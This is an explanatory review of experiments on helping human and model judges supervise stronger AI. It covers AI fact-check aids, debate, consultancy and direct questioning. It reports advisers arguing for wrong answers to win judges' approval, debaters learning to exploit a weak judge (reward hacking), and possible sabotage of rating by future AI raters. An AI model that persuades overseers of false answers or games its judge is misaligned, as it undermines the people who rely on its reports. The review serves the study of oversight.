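Bonus pay didn't solve the problem either. In a follow-up, raters earned double pay if they got at least 80% right. With this bonus, unaided raters did somewhat better on the sentences the AI had got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters with the same bonus. The extra pay also reduced the benefit of evidence to 3.5 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

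The benefit of evidence is therefore less certain than the best result suggests. If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, there would still be roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would differ significantly from no help. Raters also took longer with every kind of help, and evidence was among the slowest. Some of the gain may have come from the extra time, and an experiment that gave unaided raters the same amount of time would show how much.

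### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues later ran a third wave of trials with the same pool of raters, many of whom had by then practised on similar tasks. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the doubtful sentences, unaided accuracy was 74.1%, slightly higher than the 73.3% that less practised raters had reached with evidence.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters. Those who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence scored lower than unaided raters on the doubtful sentences (70.0% compared with 74.1%). People who can check facts well seem to gain little from the AI's searches, but its conclusions can still mislead them.

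| Who judged the doubtful sentences in the third wave | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| Unaided raters | 90.3% |
| Raters with evidence | 90.5% |
| Raters with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

These results also cast doubt on the 91.3%. Raters from the earlier trials could take part in that run, but Jain and colleagues compared it with the first wave, in which raters had less practice. Practice may therefore explain much of the two-point difference that seemed to come from evidence. Fewer people voted on each sentence in the third wave, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from the first two waves.

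Practice may not fully explain the better unaided scores, because weaker raters may have been less likely to return. Either way, a developer cannot test a form of help once and assume it will keep working. Jain and colleagues would also need to repeat the trials with current models, because the sentences came from an early chatbot and the fact-checker was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### When the helper is stronger than the rater

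Vaccaro and colleagues provide a broader view by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is approximately

g = (average score of the team − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of scores.

On average, teams of a person and an AI beat unaided people by an effect size of 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two did better alone. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Whether the AI's help looks like a success or a failure therefore depends on which comparison a researcher reports.

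The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, teams beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, teams did 0.54 worse than the AI, although they beat unaided people by 0.74. People classifying bird images, for example, scored 81% alone and 90% when they saw the predictions of an AI that scored 73%. The same interface and AI accuracy produced the disappointing result with hotel reviews, where unaided people scored only 55%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

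This fits DeepMind's results. Jain and colleagues sent people only the sentences on which people outperformed the AI, and teams tend to do best under those conditions. The two studies' findings on explanations are also consistent. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average, as one would expect if they help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong.

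Results varied greatly across the 106 experiments, most of which predate today's chatbots. In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, but they were too few to establish a benefit.

The next table uses figures from DeepMind's second wave to estimate roughly what would happen as the AI improved. It assumes that raters would respond to correct and incorrect output exactly as they did on the doubtful sentences.

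| Share of sentences the AI gets right | Unaided rater | Rater with evidence | Rater with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 73% | 70% | 60% |
| 75% | 69% | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| 90% | 70% | 78% | 82% | 90% |

On these assumptions, showing raters verdicts is the best option only when the AI is right between about 74% and 76% of the time. Below that range, raters do better with evidence, and above it, the AI alone does better than either group of raters. In practice, raters would probably trust a more accurate AI more, so they would follow it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

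Jain and colleagues note reasons besides accuracy to keep a person involved, since future AI raters might sabotage the rating process, and people and AI systems may be vulnerable to different tricks. If developers want raters to guard against a faulty or untrustworthy helper, the most important figure is how often raters are right when the helper is wrong. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, this was about 45% on DeepMind's doubtful sentences, worse than chance. When they instead saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, they no longer over-relied on the AI, but they also lost the benefit of its help on the sentences it had judged correctly.

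## Debate and direct questioning as aids to a weaker judge

The theoretical case for debate depends on replies, but the format DeepMind's raters saw, two opposing arguments, didn't allow them. Researchers have therefore tested longer debates. They have also tested a simpler approach, in which a person questions one model and decides whether to believe it.

### How a debate trial works

A debate experiment needs information that the debaters have and the judge lacks, and questions with known answers. Many researchers get both from QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about long stories. The debaters read the story, but the judge does not. The judge sees a question with two possible answers, and each debater argues for one, so one debater always has to defend a wrong answer.

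Early attempts to help judges through debate failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the story wrote one argument for each answer, but the arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole story. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same team, added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

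Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the judge decide how long a debate should last. They recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates from its debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. Each debate followed the same steps:

1. The judge reads the question and states how likely each answer is to be correct, usually close to 50% each.
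2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. They can quote short passages from the story, and the software highlights genuine quotations so that the judge can trust them.
3. The judge comments or asks questions and updates the probabilities, and the debaters reply.
4. The judge ends the debate at any point, and the last probabilities count as the verdict.

If p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue, then

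judge's score = log₂(p) − 0.05t.

A judge who is 95% sure loses 0.07 points if right and 4.3 if wrong, so false confidence costs far more than another round.

For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, a format called consultancy. The researchers told the adviser to defend the correct answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, because the adviser sometimes tries to win approval for a wrong answer.

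### Two advisers compared with one

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debates lasted three rounds and at most 900 words in total, which a judge can read in under four minutes, while the stories would take about 20. After training and a test, 21 people judged 47 questions each without learning whether they had been right. Language models also judged the same kind of debate.

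| Advisers | Judges | Question only | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who read the stories themselves answer at least 89% of such questions correctly, so Khan and colleagues' human judges came close to that without seeing the text. Because half of the answers that advisers defended were correct, the approval gap can be calculated from accuracy, as it could for Wen and colleagues' readers. With human judges and model debaters, the gap was 76 points under debate and 56 with one adviser.

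The 10-point advantage in Michael and colleagues' experiment is less certain (p = 0.04). The team added consultancy and the GPT-4 debaters partway through the project, and different people took part at different times. GPT-4 often repeated quotations, and judges found that it engaged poorly with its opponent's arguments, so a debate between two copies of it was no better than a single adviser.

Judges in the human debates still made about 25 mistakes. In 46% of them, the honest debater left out an important piece of evidence, which a better debater might have presented. But in 38% the judge did not take in a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round. More capable debaters would not fix a judge's inattention, but Michael and colleagues think that more training for judges, or a rule requiring an extra round, would prevent some of these mistakes.

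Khan and colleagues found that judges who could question the debaters were exactly as accurate as judges who read a fixed transcript. The team had expected questions to direct the debate towards whatever the judge was unsure about.

### What happens when the advisers become more persuasive

If raters fall behind as models improve, a stronger adviser should mislead them more often. Khan and colleagues tested this with model judges by making the advisers more persuasive in steps. They had one model write up to 32 versions of each argument and a second model pick the version most likely to convince a judge. The second model had not read the story, so it favored arguments that sounded right, much as the general reward model did in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment.

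With a single adviser, the judge's accuracy fell as the adviser became more persuasive. Selection helped the adviser most when it defended a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already taught the models to argue well for correct answers, leaving more room to improve when they argued for wrong ones. Better persuasion lowers accuracy if it raises approval of wrong answers more than approval of correct ones.

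Suppose an adviser argues for correct and wrong answers equally often, and wins approval for 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If selection raises these shares to 90% and 60%, the judge's accuracy drops from 75% to 65%. If the adviser always won approval, the judge would be right half of the time.

Judges of debates became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues gave Elo ratings to 20 versions of four models in a debate tournament. Models earned higher ratings when defending correct answers than when defending wrong ones, and the difference was larger for stronger debaters. If the side with the correct answer leads by 100 points, it wins 64% of debates, and if better arguments on both sides widen the lead to 140 points, it wins 69%. Persuasive skill on one side largely offsets skill on the other, so the correct side keeps an advantage as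 long as true answers are easier to defend.

This is the best evidence that how people use an adviser can determine whether stronger models help or hurt, but it comes from model judges. Khan and colleagues' human judges saw only the strongest advisers, so their results cannot show a trend as advisers get stronger. Michael and colleagues offer a rough comparison for people, because their judges faced both GPT-4, a weak adviser, and skilled human advisers.

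| Single adviser | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 61 points |
| Skilled people | About 88% | 40% | About 48 points |

The judges' false-approval rate tripled, although they also approved more correct answers. With about 40 to 50 wrong answers in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the advisers differed in more than skill. Michael and colleagues note that GPT-4's honesty training may have made it bad at lying, in which case its successors could become more capable in other ways without getting better at lying.

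The decline with one adviser also does not appear in every format. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate and to advise. When an adviser made only one statement, judges did slightly better with stronger advisers, though the difference could be due to chance.

Their results also suggest that hearing both sides matters more than having the sides respond to each other. In one comparison, "double consultancy", a judge reads arguments from two advisers who defend opposite answers but do not respond to each other.

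| Judge's accuracy | One adviser | Two advisers who do not respond | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate added nine points on both easy and hard questions. Having a second adviser accounted for nearly all of the gain on easy questions and a little over half of it on hard ones. One-turn debates worked as well as two-turn debates.

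None of these selection experiments trained debaters for long against a judge with fixed weaknesses, which is when Goodhart's law should cause the most trouble. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two recent studies that come closer. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge, which raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that training through debate produced less reward hacking than standard training on AI feedback. Debate therefore seems to reduce the incentive to mislead but not remove it.

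### Judges who can see the whole problem

A judge who hasn't read the story depends on the debaters for every fact. Debate may help such a judge mainly by bringing out the right passage, so a rater who already has the passage, or the program, would gain less. Raters often have the full material in front of them, but there is too much of it to understand or too little time to check it.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by having model judges read debates with quotations only, arguments only, or both. Judges did worst with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supported it. They did best with quotations alone, so adding the debaters' arguments made them less accurate. DeepMind similarly found that evidence helped raters while the AI's reasoning and verdicts did not. Khan and colleagues expect useful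 debate to need evidence that the judge can verify, such as trusted sources or simulation results.

Trials in which the judge sees everything have been less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models to judge stronger ones on tasks including mathematics, programming and logic. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question without help.

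*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a weaker judge. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of it acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an answer it would not have chosen. The critic made the judge substantially more accurate in three of five model pairs and made no difference in the other two.

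In the three successful pairs, the judge's false-approval rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same. Unlike the other two pairs, these had a critic that was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checked what the critic said. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge verified the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking. Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

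Later rounds of argument added almost nothing. Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate in 94–99% of cases. In this setting, debate differs little from the written critiques that OpenAI gave its contractors. Its main limit is also the same, since a critic helps only by finding something the judge would have missed.

Two trials have tested people without using a hidden text. Carro and colleagues chose ten science and technology subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with the debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

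The percentages suggest that about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With groups this small, the evidence for debate looks weaker than the 16-point rise implies. The debate judges' final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance, nor clearly better than the consultancy judges' 48.8%. The researchers had also arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject, and the debate judges began below 50%. If the debates had only made people unsure enough to guess, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%.

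The other trial, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. The 15-point difference between the two final scores is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01). The benefit was smaller for people with sceptical views, although debate reduced their overconfidence.

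Debate seems to help human judges most when it gives them facts they lack. It also seems to protect them from a lone persuasive adviser, whether or not there is a text they can't see. These trials did not test whether debate helps human judges find the error in a program or proof that they can see in full.

### Questioning a single model

Most people who use an AI system have no opposing system to argue against it, so they can only question it. In an encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model working alone. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues thought that careful questioning had helped, such as asking the model for specific facts or checking whether it contradicted itself.

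Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, obtained the data and suggest a simpler explanation for the MMLU result, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Participants sent an average of 5.6 messages on questions they got wrong and 4.5 on those they got right. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. If questioning exposed the model's mistakes, one might instead expect longer conversations to produce better answers.

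This strategy can beat both partners without anyone catching an error. If k is the share of questions the person knows and m is the model's accuracy, which for simplicity is the same on every kind of question, then

combined accuracy = k + (1 − k)m.

A person who knows 30% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest scores about 48%. If, instead of guessing, they use the answers of a model that is right 70% of the time, the pair scores 79%. The gain over the model alone is k(1 − m), where k is the share of answers the person knows and m is the model's accuracy. That is nine points here, but only 1.5 points if the model's accuracy rises to 95%. The gain disappears if the model also knows everything the person knows, and the pair's success would then be little evidence of whether people can supervise a stronger model.

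The reanalysis is only suggestive, because people probably talk longer about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. The QuALITY data showed no link between conversation length and accuracy, so deferring when in doubt does not obviously explain the gain there.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge could not help much. They recruited 192 people online and gave each one four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an older OpenAI model, which answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. They knew the model was usually right but not always. They had instructions on how to question it, including how to restart the conversation and look for contradictions, and spent a median of about seven minutes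 per question.

Before talking to the model, participants were right 55% of the time. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, which was worse than the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers (p = 0.007).

The overall figure doesn't show how rarely participants corrected the model. The model's initial answer was wrong on 192 questions, and participants ended up with the right answer on 72 of them, or 38%. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. A few others came from slips with the controls, prior knowledge or an outside source. In 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192, participants used skilful questioning to draw out a contradiction or work out the answer from what the model told them. On the questions the model got right, participants were right about 82% of the time, so they also rejected some correct answers.

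In the study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants could read the model's argument for each answer before they began. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall (73% compared with 69%). The researchers had not planned the comparison on wrong answers alone, so it needs repeating. It does agree with the 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues, whose weak model judges rejected wrong answers more often when a second model argued against them. Those judges also rejected more correct answers, which Recchia and colleagues did not see in people.

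Catching contradictions also has a limited future, because it only works on a model that gives different answers when asked the same question twice. It fails when a model is consistently wrong or deliberately keeps its answers consistent.

### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first experiment could not look anything up. For a second one, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, mostly for weeks of work, and gave them the whole internet except for AI tools. Each person answered 48 questions from the same four subjects in four steps:

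1. They read the question and stated how likely each answer was.
2. They read the answer and reasoning of GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and updated their probabilities.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes.
4. They stated their final probabilities.

Half of them also received a list of questions, written by the same model, that they could research to check its answer. The pay was $17.50 per question, and a later group of 39 people could earn another $15 for each correct answer.

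| Group | People | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 53* | 74% |
| The same, with suggested questions to research | 53* | 73% |
| Online research only | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer, accepted without checking | None | 75% |

*Approximate, since the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random.

After about 16 hours of research each, participants were therefore no more accurate than the model alone. The suggested questions didn't help either, and among the first 67 participants, those who received them did slightly worse. Legal, medical and language experts had judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Participants who received them became less confident than the other group in the model's correct answers, but not in its wrong ones.

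Ten people worked without the model, though the researchers did not assign them at random. On average they matched the 106 people who saw the model's answers, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw the answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer may have pulled everyone towards the model's level, lifting the weakest participants and holding back the best, but ten people are too few to be sure.

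Most worryingly, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This included the later group, who would lose $15 for each mistake.

### Seeing the model's answer first

Recchia and colleagues attribute this rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what one already believes. The participants had good reason to believe the model at first, because they knew it was usually right, but they then handled the evidence in a biased way. A wrong answer normally comes with some true statements, and a person who checks one of those may take it as support for the conclusion.

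A made-up case shows how quickly a rater can become overconfident by giving weak evidence too much weight. A rater believes that an answer is 75% likely to be right and checks three of its supporting claims. Such claims are true for 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, so a true claim is only weak evidence that the answer is right. After finding that all three are true, the rater should be 81% confident. A rater who finds the same facts but treats each true claim as twice as likely to come with a correct answer as with a wrong one will be 96% confident.

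People who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers as they learn more, though any one of them may be unlucky and find misleading evidence. The rise in confidence in Recchia and colleagues' data suggests that something went wrong, but their experiment cannot show that seeing the answer first was the cause. The web may have been misleading on those questions. A group that did its research before seeing the model's answer would separate the two explanations.

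Other experiments also suggest that prior beliefs affect how people use an adviser. In the COVID-19 trial, judges whose single adviser agreed with what they believed hardly changed in accuracy (60.0% before and 61.3% after). In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were equally good at persuading unsure people of true and false claims, but less successful with falsehoods when people were already confident of the truth. This protection is limited, because people started with at least 90% confidence in only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

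Model judges can be misled too. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave model judges tools for checking an AI agent's work and added one false note presented as coming from an authority. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts the judges had otherwise got right, even though they had collected decisive evidence against it.

These findings matter because a real rater nearly always sees the model's answer before judging it. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. But the model has chosen its own answer and is usually right, whereas the advisers in most debate trials defended a wrong answer half of the time. Judges in those trials had good reason to be suspicious, while a rater who works with a good model has less reason each year and may guess the model's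 view even without seeing it.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial in which a method of assisting human judges had beaten simply showing them the answer that a leading model preferred. Carro and colleagues' later trial is not an example, because its single adviser defended an assigned answer. When a model is already good, however, it is hard for any such method to improve on its overall accuracy. Khan and colleagues' human judges reached the correct verdict 88% of the time under debate. If judges had that accuracy on both the right and the wrong answers of a model that is right 90% of the time, they would misjudge 12% of its answers, compared with 10% for someone who accepted everything, but only 1.5% of the answers they approved would be wrong.
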